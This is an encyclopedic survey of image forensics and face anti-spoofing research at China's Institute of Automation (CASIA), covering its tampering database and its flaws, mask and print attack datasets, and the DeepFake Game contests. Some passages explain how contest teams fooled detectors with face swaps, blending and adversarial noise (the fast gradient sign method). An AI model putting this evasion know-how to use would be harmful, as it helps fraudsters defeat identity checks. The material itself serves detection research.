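# Image forensics and deepfake detection at the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA)

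## The institute and its database of edited photographs

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) is a state research institute in Beijing that works on pattern recognition and computer vision. Its published databases carry the same name, so "CASIA" in a paper on image forensics usually means a set of test pictures and not the institute. Image forensics means examining a picture's own data to tell whether someone has altered it. Jing Dong, Wei Wang, Tieniu Tan and Bo Peng have done most of this work at the institute. Dong earned a doctorate there in 2010 and became a professor in its pattern recognition laboratory. According to a staff page of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peng arrived as a doctoral student in 2013 and later helped organize contests between deepfake makers and detectors. Stan Z. Li and Zhen Lei worked on faces, including databases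 of attempts to fool face recognition cameras.

An edited photograph is a real picture in which someone has replaced a part. Splicing pastes in a region from another image, while copy-move copies a region to another place in the same image. In a presentation attack, which may involve no editing, the attacker holds a photo, a screen or a mask in front of a face recognition camera. In a deepfake, deep learning has generated or replaced a person's face or voice. A detector therefore looks for different signs in each case, such as a mismatch between a pasted region and its surroundings, the flatness of a printed face, or statistical patterns left by a generator.

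Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the threshold chosen for raising an alarm, but it describes performance only on the collection used for the test. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one collection and test it on another to see whether it learned more than the quirks of the first.

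### What the database contains

Dong, Wang and Tan (2013), in *CASIA Image Tampering Detection Evaluation Database*, introduced a collection that exists in two versions.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic images | 800 | 7,491 |
| Edited images | 921 | 5,123 |
| File formats | JPEG | JPEG, TIFF and a few BMP |
| Size in pixels | 384 × 256 | 320 × 240 to 800 × 600 |

Kadam, Ahirrao and colleagues (2021) report in *Detection and Localization of Multiple Image Splicing using MobileNet V1* that the makers edited the pictures by hand in Adobe Photoshop CS3, using subjects such as animals, buildings, plants, interiors and textures. Kadam and colleagues count 925 edited images in version 1, while others count 921. For version 2, the makers also resized, deformed or blurred what they pasted, which makes many of the forgeries hard to see.

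In the database's file names, `Au_ani_00001` is an authentic picture of an animal, and `Tp_D_CRN_S_N_cha00063_art00014_11818` is a tampered picture. The D after `Tp` means that the pasted region came from a different image; an S in that position would mean it came from the same image, which is called copy-move. The middle letters encode the editing techniques, and they are followed by the source picture, the target picture and a serial number. In *Deep Matching and Validation Network*, Wu, AbdAlmageed and Natarajan (2017) used these names to pair each spliced image with the photographs it came from, so that they could test whether a program recognizes the source of a pasted region.

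Some of the file names are wrong, so the published counts differ. The usual figures for version 2 are 3,274 copy-move and 1,849 spliced images. Wu and colleagues give 3,302 and 1,821. A later correction of the file names moved 39 images from copy-move to splicing and 60 the other way, which gives 3,295 and 1,828. The disagreement affects about half a percent of the edited images and can hardly change an average score.

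More seriously, the database had no masks, the black-and-white images marking the edited pixels. Without them, researchers can test whether a program identifies edited pictures, but not whether it locates the edits. Other researchers later made masks and had to revise them to remove noise. They also took over distributing the pictures after the original server went offline.

### An early detector from the same group

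Wang, Dong and Tan were building detectors before they described their database. Wei Wang's list of *Publications* includes a 2009 splicing detector that works on colour and a 2010 paper, *Image Tampering Detection Based on Stationary Distribution of Markov Chain*. According to *Analysing Statistical methods for Automatic Detection of Image Forgery* (2021), the 2010 detector models the edges in a colour channel as a Markov chain and passes the result to a standard classifier.

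The program first separates brightness from colour and keeps a colour channel. The eye is less sensitive to detail in colour than in brightness, so an editor who blends a paste by eye may leave a rougher seam in the colour channel. The program then computes an edge image, in which each value measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbour. Values are near zero in smooth sky and large along an outline.

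The program then treats these values as the states of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. It counts how often one value follows another and turns the counts into a table of transition probabilities, *P*. It then computes the stationary distribution π, which satisfies π*P* = π and gives the share of time the chain would spend in each state in the long run.

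Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two states, "flat" and "edge". If flat passes to edge 10% of the time and edge passes to flat 60% of the time, the long-run share of flat is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If someone blurs a pasted outline, the edge spreads over several pixels, edge passes to flat only 40% of the time, and the share of flat drops to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. These long-run shares, called the stationary distribution, are the numbers used to describe the picture. A support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of examples, learns from labelled pictures which distributions are associated with editing.

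A chain with *n* states has *n*² transition probabilities but only *n* long-run shares, so the stationary distribution is a shorter description and the classifier needs fewer training pictures. However, the shares are calculated over the whole image, so they cannot show where the edit is. The classifier will also use any difference in edge statistics between the authentic and edited folders, whatever caused it.

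### What saving a JPEG twice leaves behind

Locating an edit requires a trace that varies across the picture, such as the one left by JPEG compression. The group also studied this trace in papers from 2011 and 2014.

A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to describe each block by 64 coefficients, one for each spatial frequency. It then divides each coefficient by a fixed step and rounds to the nearest whole number. This rounding loses information. A higher quality setting uses a smaller step.

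If the first save rounds a coefficient with step 5, the coefficient can only be 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on when a program opens the file. A second save with step 3 divides these values by 3, giving 0, 1.67, 3.33, 5, 6.67, 8.33 and 10, and rounds them to 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. No stored value can be 1, 4, 6 or 9, so a histogram of the stored values over all blocks has gaps there, whereas a single save with step 3 would fill every bin. The pattern repeats every *q*₁ / gcd(*q*₁, *q*₂) bins, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the first and second steps and gcd is their greatest common divisor; in this example, that is every five bins. When the second step is larger, the histogram shows regular peaks and valleys instead of gaps.

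People often save honest photographs twice, so the gaps left by double compression don't prove that an image is forged. In *Fast, automatic and fine-grained tampered JPEG image detection via DCT coefficient analysis*, Lin, He and colleagues (2009) argued that in a forged JPEG the untouched background shows these gaps, while the pasted part usually does not. Either the pasted part never went through the first save, or its old grid of 8 × 8 blocks no longer lines up with the new one. (A paste at a random position has a 1 in 64 chance of lining up.) Blocks whose values fall in the background's gaps are therefore likely to have been pasted in.

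The method turns this into a probability for each block. Suppose 1,000 blocks fall within one period of five bins, with 320 in each of the three full bins and 20 in each of the two nearly empty ones. A pasted block should have an equal chance, 0.2, of landing in each bin. An untouched block follows the histogram, so its chance is about 0.02 for each nearly empty bin and 0.32 for each full one. If both kinds of block are equally likely beforehand, a block in a nearly empty bin is pasted with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or 91%. For a block in a full bin, the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.32), or 38%. A single histogram gives weak evidence, but 64 frequencies and three colour channels provide up to 192 histograms, although those for the high frequencies are mostly zeros and useless. The method combines the evidence into a map of the picture. The program divides the map into suspect and unsuspect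 blocks, then measures how cleanly the two groups separate and how closely the suspect blocks cluster. A support vector machine uses these measurements to classify the whole image.

Lin and colleagues had students build a test set from 50 pictures, each saved twice as a JPEG at every combination of ten first and ten second quality settings. This produced 10,000 images, half edited and half authentic, with the same settings used for both halves. The method's average detection rate on this set was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when the second save was of fairly high quality, and no better than chance when both saves used the same quality. It also fails if the original was not a JPEG, or if someone resizes, rotates or crops the finished forgery so that the JPEG grid shifts.

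### Scores that belong to the database

In *A Possible Pitfall in the Experimental Analysis of Tampering Detection Algorithms*, Cattaneo and Roscigno (2014) tested the method on the CASIA database, by then the de facto standard for such tests. Despite that record, the method appeared to do very well. They suspected the pictures and, on closer inspection, found statistical artifacts that made detection easier. They then put together another set in which features such as the JPEG quality factor were evenly spread, and the method performed worse on it.

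Cattaneo, Roscigno and Ferraro Petrillo (2018) tested this suspicion more directly in *Improving the experimental analysis of tampered image detection algorithms for biometric systems*. They wrote variants of the detector tuned to the artifacts, and these scored higher than the original on the CASIA pictures, which would not be expected if the artifacts had nothing to do with the high scores. On a new, unbiased set, the scores of the original and the variants all fell steeply. This is good evidence that a detector can score higher on the database without being better at finding edits, but the study tested only one family of detectors, so it doesn't show how much other methods benefit.

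The 2021 study partly closed that gap. It rebuilt five published detectors that use hand-designed features, because none came with code. The four that it reran on version 2 scored about 97%. When trained on version 2 and tested on four collections from outside the institute, the same four scored between 42% and 63%. These test sets had roughly equal numbers of authentic and edited images, so guessing would score about 50%. The detectors scored only between 56% and 68% on version 1, although the same people had made it with the same software. A change of scene or camera can also lower a sound detector's score, so a drop in a cross-dataset test does not by itself show that the database is flawed. However, a drop to the level of guessing suggests that very little of what these programs had learned was about editing.

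One giveaway is the file format. Mandala (2026), in *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis*, points out that 3,059 of the 5,123 edited images in version 2 are TIFF files and that none of the authentic ones are. A detector that checks only whether the file is a TIFF reaches an AUC of 0.80. This figure follows from the counts. In a random pair of one edited and one authentic image, the edited one is a TIFF and ranks higher 59.7% of the time, and the other 40.3% of pairs are ties, which count half. Adding image dimensions and file size raises the AUC to 0.92, still without using any pixel data.

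Mandala therefore discards the TIFF files and tests a new detector on the JPEGs alone. It resaves each picture at seven quality levels, measures how much the pixels change each time, and trains decision trees on the results. The AUC is 0.990, or 0.976 when no source photograph appears in both training and test data. Without retraining, the detector gets 0.708 on spliced image blocks from Columbia University and 0.499, no better than chance, on the copy-move collection CoMoFoD. These lower scores make it less clear that the JPEGs alone are a sound test.

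A detector that looks for clashing compression histories should find little in copy-move images, because all their pixels come from one file with one history. The detector finds nothing on CoMoFoD, but it scores 0.987 on the CASIA copy-move images. The paper gives 0.992 for copy-move and 0.987 for splicing, but these figures should be swapped because it reads the S in the file names as "splicing" when it stands for "same". Mandala concludes that the way the database's makers produced their copy-move images left compression traces of its own. If so, a detector may score well by recognizing files that have been through the makers' editing and saving routine, whether or not their content was changed. Lin and colleagues had guarded against this by saving the authentic half of their pictures twice as well.

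### Checking the scene and not the file

Peng, Wang, Dong and Tan also looked for evidence of editing in the scene a picture shows, rather than in the file's data. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences page lists a series of their papers from 2015 to 2018 on whether the things in a picture could have stood together in front of one camera. Several concern lighting in three dimensions. The shading on a face depends on where the light comes from, so one can use a 3D model of the face to work out the lighting from the shading, and two faces in one photograph should give compatible results. A 2017 paper uses perspective. A nose looks larger relative to the ears from close up than from far away, so a face pasted in from a picture taken at another distance has the wrong distortion. A 2018 paper uses contact between objects and planes, since resting on the same floor or table limits the size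 and tilt that objects can have in the image. Such evidence should survive another round of JPEG compression much better than gaps in a histogram do. However, it requires a suitable scene, and a retouched landscape with no face and no object of known shape offers little to measure.

### The database in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose AI models can now attempt this kind of reasoning without any geometry. *Spliced, or not spliced, that is the question* (Nath, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could distinguish 3,100 authentic JPEGs from 600 spliced ones in version 2. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and newer models have since far surpassed it. Some of its explanations were based on implausible content rather than pixels, such as a chick that was too small beside some ants, or a yellow-spotted salamander among marine iguanas.

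| Prompt | All images | Authentic | Spliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.65% | 88.07% | 85.50% |
| With four labelled examples | 94.02% | 97.32% | 76.50% |
| With four examples and written reasoning | 93.76% | 96.16% | 81.33% |

The first column overstates the model's ability, because a program that always answered "authentic" would score 83.8% on this mix. The average of the other two columns is a fairer guide, and it barely changes between the first two rows, from 86.8% to 86.9%. The labelled examples mostly made the model more likely to answer "authentic", so it missed 54 more forgeries, and its accuracy on spliced pictures of buildings fell from 78% to 56%. With written reasoning, the average rises modestly to 88.7%.

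These are respectable results for a model with no special training, and because Nath left out the TIFF files, the model could not have relied on file format, the crudest clue. But the pictures had been in circulation for over a decade, and some may have been in the model's training data. When asked the bare question, the model also wrongly flagged 370 authentic photographs, about 12% of them. If one photograph in a hundred were spliced, a rate chosen only for illustration, about one in fifteen flagged photographs would be spliced.

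The 2013 database contains forgeries made in Photoshop CS3 but no edits by generative models. *SARIF* (2026), which adapts the general image segmentation model Segment Anything to locate forged regions, includes tests on CocoGlide, a collection of pictures with repainted regions, and TGIF, a collection of AI-generated forgeries. The method remains competitive on both, but when its first stage picks up an unreliable cue, the stage that should refine the mask amplifies the error, a weakness that newer pictures alone will not fix.

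## Databases for telling a live face from a photo, screen or mask

A face recognition system compares the face in front of a camera with a stored one. A good photograph of the right person can pass that comparison, so phones, door locks and payment terminals need a second check. This check, called face anti-spoofing, decides whether the face is live or a presentation attack. Groups at CASIA have published databases for it since 2012. Detectors do much better on familiar data than on new data, as they do with edited photographs, but in anti-spoofing the database makers designed many of the harder tests themselves.

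### What a detector measures and how it errs

An ordinary colour camera is enough to check texture. Printing shifts colours and loses fine detail, and a filmed screen often shows moiré, the wavy bands that appear when two pixel grids overlap. A depth camera measures the distance to each point, so it can show that a photo is a sheet of paper, but a mask has depth like a face. An infrared camera records light the eye can't see, and skin and printed paper can look quite different in that light. Motion cues include blinking, head turns and the faint colour changes that each heartbeat causes in the skin. A replayed video also contains blinking. A mask hides most of the pulse because it covers the skin.

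A detector can wrongly accept an attack or wrongly reject a live person. Suppose it accepts 10 of 200 attacks (5%) and rejects 10 of 1,000 live people (1%). The average error is (5% + 1%) / 2 = 3%. Dividing all 20 errors by all 1,200 attempts gives only 1.7%, because this test included many more live people than attacks. The average does not depend on that mix, so most papers report it, and the error rates below are averages of this kind unless the text names another measure. However, the average gives equal weight to two errors with very different consequences. A bank, for example, would rather ask a customer to try again than let a thief in.

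### Four databases of presentation attacks

| Database | People | Videos | Cameras | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-FASD (2012) | 50 | 600 | Colour, three image qualities | Bent photo, cut photo, replayed video |
| CASIA-SURF (2019) | 1,000 | 21,000 | Intel RealSense: colour, depth, infrared | Six kinds of cut photo |
| CeFA (2020) | 1,607 | 23,538 | Intel RealSense: colour, depth, infrared | Print, replayed video, 3D-printed and silica gel masks |
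| HiFiMask (2021) | 75 | 54,600 | Seven devices, mostly phones | Transparent, plaster and resin masks |

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2012) introduced CASIA-FASD in *A face antispoofing database with diverse attacks*. According to *Biometric Database*, a listing by the US standards institute NIST, each person appears in three genuine and nine fake clips. The baseline detector subtracts a more blurred copy of the picture from a less blurred one, which leaves the fine facial detail that the extra blur removed. A classifier then learns how this detail differs between live and fake faces. The detector's equal error rate, measured at the threshold where it accepts fake faces and rejects live ones at the same rate, was 17%.

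*CASIA-SURF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) raised the number of people from 50 to 1,000, all Chinese, and added depth and infrared channels. Each person appears once live and six times holding a colour print of their own face, flat or curved, with the eyes, nose or mouth cut out. The 21,000 videos are 7,000 recordings counted once for each of the three channels, and the CeFA total is calculated the same way. Zhang and colleagues left out replayed videos because a screen appears black in the depth image, which makes the attack too easy to detect. They describe the infrared channel as measuring heat, but *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) lists the infrared channel of CeFA, which also used a RealSense camera, as near-infrared. Near-infrared cameras record reflected light rather than heat.

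Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *CASIA-SURF CeFA*, added ethnic labels. The prints and replays show 500 people from each of three groups (African, East Asian and Central Asian), and the mask attacks involve a further 107 people. HiFiMask, introduced by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) in *Contrastive Context-Aware Learning for 3D High-Fidelity Mask Face Presentation Attack Detection*, has far fewer people but includes 225 realistic masks, three for each person. In half of its scenes, the lamps pulse 42 to 240 times a minute to imitate a heartbeat and mislead detectors that check for a pulse. According to *3D High-Fidelity Mask Face Presentation Attack Detection Challenge* (2021), 195 teams registered for a contest on the database, and 12 of the 18 finalists came from companies.

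Stan Z. Li co-authored all four databases. The CASIA-SURF paper lists Li's affiliations as Westlake University and CASIA. In the HiFiMask paper, Macau University of Science and Technology replaces CASIA. Jun Wan and Zhen Lei, both at CASIA, continued the series without Li.

### How the CASIA-SURF baseline combines colour, depth and infrared

The program first finds the face, fits a 3D model to it and blacks out everything else, so that the background can't affect the result. It then feeds the colour, depth and infrared pictures into separate copies of ResNet-18, a standard image recognition network with 18 layers in five blocks. Each block produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the picture.

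Zhang and colleagues combine the three by weighting their feature maps after the third block, then stacking them and passing the stack to the remaining blocks. The simplest method would stack the maps without weighting them. For each map *c*, the program computes the average of all its values, *z*<sub>c</sub>. Two small layers of the network turn the list of averages into weights *s*<sub>c</sub> between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies every value in map *c* by *s*<sub>c</sub>. Suppose a depth map that responds to curved surfaces gets a weight of 0.9 and a colour map that responds to brightness gets 0.1. A value of 2 then becomes 1.8 in the depth map and 0.2 in the colour map. The network computes new weights for every picture, and training adjusts the layers that produce them.

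The final version does this after the third, fourth and fifth blocks. Early blocks keep fine detail such as paper texture, and later ones respond to larger shapes. The program averages each combined map to a single number, joins the numbers from all three levels into one list, and uses the list to classify the face as live or fake.

| Input and method | Average error | Live faces accepted when 1 attack in 10,000 gets through |
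|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 21.0% | 14.6% |
| Infrared alone | 19.4% | 15.9% |
| Depth alone | 3.6% | 67.3% |
| All three, stacked | 4.7% | 17.8% |
| All three, weighted once | 2.4% | 56.8% |
| All three, weighted at three levels, 34 layers | 0.8% | 95.2% |

The last column is closer to what a payment system needs, and the methods differ far more clearly there than in the average. But only about four of the 40,252 fake test images get through at that setting, so a few odd images could change the figures a lot. The improvement from 2.4% to 0.8% also comes from better training settings and a larger network as well as the extra levels.

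Depth images contribute most to detection, as expected when every attack is a sheet of paper. With colour alone, the detector rejected 1.6% of live faces and accepted 40.3% of attacks, which matters for cheaper systems that have only a colour camera. *A Dataset and Benchmark Towards Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing Under Surveillance Scenarios* (2021) notes that CASIA-SURF has no variety of camera models and that its depth images contain a grid pattern left by poor preprocessing. A detector tuned to one depth sensor may therefore fail on another.

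### New collections, ethnic groups and masks

Zhang and colleagues also trained a published colour-video detector on CASIA-SURF and tested it on CASIA-FASD. Its error was 37.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this the best result in their comparison, although their table lists 30.9% for a detector trained on other data. CASIA-SURF was more useful as a first stage of training. Training the detector on it before OULU-NPU, a collection of phone videos, reduced the error on that collection's hardest test from 13.5% to 7.2%.

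CeFA shows that performance on new data drops more for some groups of people than for others. Liu and colleagues tested a three-channel fusion model trained on CASIA-SURF and a colour-only model trained on OULU-NPU.

| Model | East Asian | African | Central Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, depth and infrared | 11.4% | 13.9% | 19.6% |
| Colour only | 15.4% | 14.2% | 26.1% |

They attribute the gaps to the many East Asian faces in both training sets. This explanation fits the first row better than the second, where African faces have the lowest error. Even the 11.4% error for East Asian faces is many times the error of such models on CASIA-SURF, so changing the dataset raised the error more than changing the ethnic group. CeFA also contains replayed videos and masks, which CASIA-SURF lacks.

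With CeFA, Liu and colleagues could vary ethnic group and attack type separately or together. Their baseline detector also uses motion, by compressing seven video frames into one image. When it was trained on one ethnic group and tested on the other two, its average error was 2.2%. With all groups in training but a new kind of attack in the test, the error was 4.0%. When both were new, it was 31.8%, far more than the two effects combined. In the worst of these combined tests, the detector accepted 78.2% of attacks. A system can therefore pass separate checks for fairness and for new attacks but fail badly when a new attack comes from a member of an unfamiliar group.

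On HiFiMask, a standard 50-layer network had an error of 4.7% when training included all three mask materials. When one material was left out of training and used for the test, the error averaged 18.5%, and for transparent masks it was 34.0%. Liu and colleagues then trained the network on pairs of pictures, such as the same person live and in a resin mask, so that it would learn the difference in material and ignore the person. This cut the error on familiar masks to 2.4%, but the error on unseen transparent masks fell only to 32.5%.

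### One detector for masks and digital forgeries

All these attacks are presentation attacks, which take place in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a prepared video into the system in place of the camera's picture. A deepfake can be used in either kind of attack. If the attacker shows it to the camera on a phone, moiré or a flat depth image may reveal the screen. If the attacker injects it as a file, there is no screen to detect, so a detector must find traces of the forgery itself. A genuine recording of the victim has no such traces, so if the attacker injects one, the system has to check where the video came from.

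Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, built UniAttackData for detectors meant to catch both physical and digital attacks. It includes 1,800 people from CeFA (more than the 1,607 in the original CeFA paper), each with one live video, two print attacks, one replay attack and up to 12 digital attacks. Six of the digital methods swap, edit or animate the face. The other six are adversarial, making small changes to the pixels to mislead a neural network. Yang and colleagues reported at a CVPR workshop in 2023 that anti-spoofing models are vulnerable to such changes. The database covers forged files but not how an attacker would inject them. Fang and colleagues count 29,706 videos, but later papers give 28,706, which is consistent with three physical attacks per person.

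A single detector now has to class both physical attacks, such as paper prints, and digital attacks, such as face swaps, as fake, although they have almost nothing in common except that neither is a live face. Fang and colleagues start from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They use fixed phrases such as "a photo of a spoof face" to represent what all attacks share, and separate learned phrases to represent live faces, physical attacks and digital attacks. Training pulls the learned phrases towards the fixed ones, so that the detector retains what all attacks share while learning the details of each kind.

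With every kind of attack in training, the error was 0.52%. When they trained on only digital or only physical attacks and tested on the other kind, it averaged 22.42%. The AUC was still about 0.92, so much of the error came from the threshold, which they had set using the kind of attack seen in training. With a threshold chosen afterwards from the test results, the equal error rate was 15.72%, which is lower but still too high to be safe.

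Earlier combined collections merged databases with different people and backgrounds, so a detector could learn who was in the picture instead of whether the face was real. UniAttackData removes that shortcut by showing every person under every kind of attack. Fang and colleagues take the lower errors on their data as evidence that this works, but the errors could also be lower because the data are easier, since even a standard 50-layer network had an error of only 1.35%. The team made the digital forgeries by altering each face and pasting it back into the original background, so a detector may learn to recognize this procedure, as with the CASIA collection of edited photographs.

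### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

In *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025), Liu, Yuan and colleagues, again including Wan and Lei, enlarged the collection to 2,875 people and 697,347 videos by drawing on CASIA-SURF, CeFA and HiFiMask. The enlarged collection, UniAttackData+, has 14 physical and 40 digital attacks, seven of which use diffusion models, the technology behind many current image generators. The new detector chooses among learned prompts in three steps, first between physical and digital attacks, then between broad groups such as flat attacks and masks, and last between specific types such as prints and replays.

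| What is new in the test | Average error |
|---|---|
| People only | 7.31% |
| Attack methods, such as a different face-swapping program | 14.26% |
| Whole types of attack: 3D masks and generated faces | 25.68% |

Four of the eight other detectors in the last test had errors above 40%. Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure, because only 2.6% of the videos are live. On new people, one competing detector was 96.5% accurate but had an average error of 17.3%. Liu and colleagues also trained their detector on four outside collections and tested it on five others. Its equal error rate averaged 12.3%, ranging from 3.84% on a small set of prints and replays to 24.92% on DFDC, a large set of face-swap videos.

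Researchers elsewhere now use the institute's data to train models that explain their answers. In *UniShield*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a graph linking each kind of attack to visible clues and used it to write 52,025 questions and answers about faces from the CASIA collections. They trained a general vision-language model on these, then rewarded it for correct answers and for explanations that matched the graph. They report high accuracy, but the test has the same six kinds of attack as the training data, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind. The reward also doesn't guarantee that the clues in an explanation are the ones the model used to reach its answer.

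## Contests between deepfake makers and detectors

In 2021, Bo Peng, Wei Wang, Jing Dong and others at CASIA started the DeepFake Game Competition, in which some teams make deepfakes and others try to detect them. They did so because a forger can study a detector and adjust to it, while a published database of presentation attacks stays fixed. The contests cover face swaps, which replace one person's face with another's in a photograph or video.

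### Making and detecting a face swap

The first widely known deepfake program, from 2017, has one encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from such a list. Because both people share the encoder, the list mostly describes what their pictures have in common, such as pose, expression and lighting, and each decoder adds one person's features. To put Anna's face into a video of Ben, the program encodes Ben's face in every frame and rebuilds it with Anna's decoder, so that Anna smiles where Ben smiled. It then blends the new face into the frame.

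DeepFaceLab, a popular free tool, must be retrained for each pair of people. Newer programs such as FaceShifter and SimSwap take the identity from one picture and the pose and expression from another, so they can swap any two faces without retraining.

Early detectors often looked for one sign, such as a lack of blinking or lip movements that don't match the sounds. Forgers can remove such a sign once they know about it. Most current detectors are image classifiers that learn which features to use from faces labelled real or fake. These features may include the seam around the face, a difference in sharpness between face and background, or the texture left by one particular deepfake program.

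### The 2021 contest

*DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with six one-week phases, in which makers and detectors took turns. All the material came from Celeb-DF v2, a collection of 590 genuine and 5,639 fake videos of celebrities. Each maker submitted 1,000 face-swapped images, using people and frames the organizers specified. Detection teams could train only on the collection's training videos and any further fakes they made from them.

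A detector's score was its average AUC over all the fake sets on the makers' latest leaderboard, each compared with the same 1,000 genuine images. A maker's score was

*S* = similarity + noise + identity + 2 × (1 − average AUC),

where the AUC is averaged over the latest detectors. The similarity term compares the fake with the original frame, the noise term penalizes grainy pictures, and the identity term uses a face recognition network to check that the new face resembles the right person. If a maker brings the average AUC down from 0.9 to 0.6, the last term rises by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points.

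| Detection phase | Fake sets faced | Detectors ranked | Best AUC | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Second | 10 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Third | 21 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The typical detector fell further behind in each phase, but the best one recovered in the last. The makers' final scores show the same recovery. Their best score was 2.83 against the second-phase detectors and 2.42 when the organizers rescored the fakes against the third-phase detectors. The pictures had not changed, so the drop must come from the AUC term. If the same entry was best both times, the detectors' average AUC against it rose by about 0.2.

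The winning makers, from the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFlytek, retrained FaceShifter for each pair of faces and then added adversarial noise. For this they trained a detector of their own and used the fast gradient sign method, which changes a picture *x* into

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*).

Here *L* is the detector's error, and its gradient ∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L* shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase that error. Each pixel's value then changes by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. Such noise often misleads other detectors too, because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns. Finally, the team smoothed the result to protect its noise score and pasted only the face region back into the frame.

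The Shenzhen University team that built the winning detector blended deepfaked faces into genuine pictures to get more varied fakes, and added adversarial noise to its training images until the attacked images made up 75% of the fakes. The network sorted pictures into three classes (genuine, fake, and fake with adversarial noise), and the team added the probabilities of the last two together. Two other teams finished in the top three for both making and detecting fakes, so experience in making fakes probably helped in detecting them.

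This preparation did little to help detectors catch other forgeries. *DFGC 2021* reports that the best AUC of any final detector was 0.682 on DFDC, the dataset from Facebook's 2020 detection contest, and 0.732 on another collection, FaceForensics++. A detector's AUC in the game was almost unrelated to its AUC on DFDC, with a correlation of 0.065. The winner of Facebook's contest also did worse outside its own contest, scoring 0.984 on that contest's test videos, 0.717 on videos gathered from the web and 0.682 on the fakes from the game.

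The organizers concluded that new forgery methods and adversarial noise are a serious problem for detectors, but that a team can still do well if it finds out what the forgers are doing. Teams could submit up to ten times a day and see their scores, and they made 1,050 submissions in the last phase alone. A news agency checking a video gets no such feedback, so its results would probably be closer to the typical team's than to the winner's 0.94.

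### The 2022 contest

The second contest, described in *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), replaced the celebrity images with new videos of 40 paid volunteers. Each volunteer imitated a scene from a classic film, line by line. The organizers paired the volunteers by gender, age and ethnic group, and makers swapped the faces within each of the 20 pairs. In each of three rounds, an entry consisted of 80 clips of about five seconds each. The organizers compressed some of both the genuine and the fake clips as a social network would.

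They also changed the makers' score, because the automatic measures of similarity and noise had not always matched what people saw. Five graduate students from the laboratory now rated every clip from 1 to 5 for realism, picture quality, expression, mouth movement and resemblance to the right person. The score was the sum of the average ratings for these five criteria plus 10 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the average probability of being fake that the three best detectors gave the clip. If the last term is above 5, these detectors on average rated the clip as more likely genuine than fake.

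Detection teams could train on any public data except the contest's own. The final test combined unseen volunteers with a second set of clips from face-swapping apps and YouTube, mostly film and television scenes. The three prizewinners and the team in last place had these AUCs:

| Team | Volunteers, public test | Volunteers, hidden test | Apps and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| HanChen | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
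| OPDAI | 0.930 | 0.884 | 0.851 |
| guanjz | 0.948 | 0.911 | 0.746 |
| walk_at_zoo | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.451 |

The last-place team had the best result of the eight finalists on clips of the hidden volunteers, but its detector did worse than guessing on the clips from apps and YouTube, where it flagged 83% of the genuine ones as fake. The winner, HanChen, combined three large networks and trained them on nine public collections. Its detector still missed 22% of the fakes in the final test and wrongly flagged 13% of the genuine clips.

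Among the deepfake makers, the team JoyFang won with DeepFaceLab, better blending and a deblurring step. It beat the plain DeepFaceLab swap that the organizers had entered for comparison by 2.6 points. About 2.4 of those points came from fooling the detectors, so the added blending and deblurring did far more to fool the detectors than to improve the human ratings. Adversarial noise helped less than in 2021. JoyFang's other entry in the last round used the same steps plus noise and scored lower against the detectors (4.4 points, compared with 5.0), perhaps because video compression damages such fine noise.

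Two of the 16 entries in the last round passed 5 points, and the organizers concluded that the best detectors "still struggle when facing the best quality deepfake videos". The winning detector's overall AUC of 0.909 is compatible with this because it also covers many crude fakes. The weakest entry in the round scored only 0.7 points against the detectors. But the failures of weaker tools do little to protect the public when a forger can choose the best one, so the makers were ahead on the fakes that mattered most.

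### How real a fake looks

A fake that a program detects easily may still deceive many viewers, and the reverse also happens. The group therefore began predicting how realistic people find a deepfake, which could help estimate the harm a video might do as it spreads. *Visual Realism Assessment for Face-swap Videos* (2023) introduced the first benchmark for this task, using the fakes from the 2022 contest. Common measures of picture similarity and video quality predicted the human ratings poorly. Features from the winning 2022 detector predicted them best, which suggests that detectors and people react to some of the same flaws.

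The organizers turned the task into a contest in 2023. According to *Beyond Detection* (2023), written by participants, the ratings again came from five people. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) later showed in *DREAM* that this is too few. When two separate groups each gave a video about five ratings, their rankings had a correlation of only about 0.75. A model that disagreed with the contest's ratings could therefore have been right about what most people would see.

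For DREAM, the group recruited 3,500 people in China, most of whom had never heard of deepfakes. After a short lesson, each person watched 40 silent videos from a set of 1,400 fakes and 120 genuine clips, rated them from 1 (highly obvious traces of forgery) to 5 (no traces), and described what looked wrong. This gave 140,000 ratings, or about 92 per video. Another five videos with known answers served as a check, and the 44% of participants who failed it had to repeat the lesson and the session. The correlation between two groups' rankings of the videos rose to 0.968 when each group had 46 ratings per video. Participants most often reported blurring and flickering.

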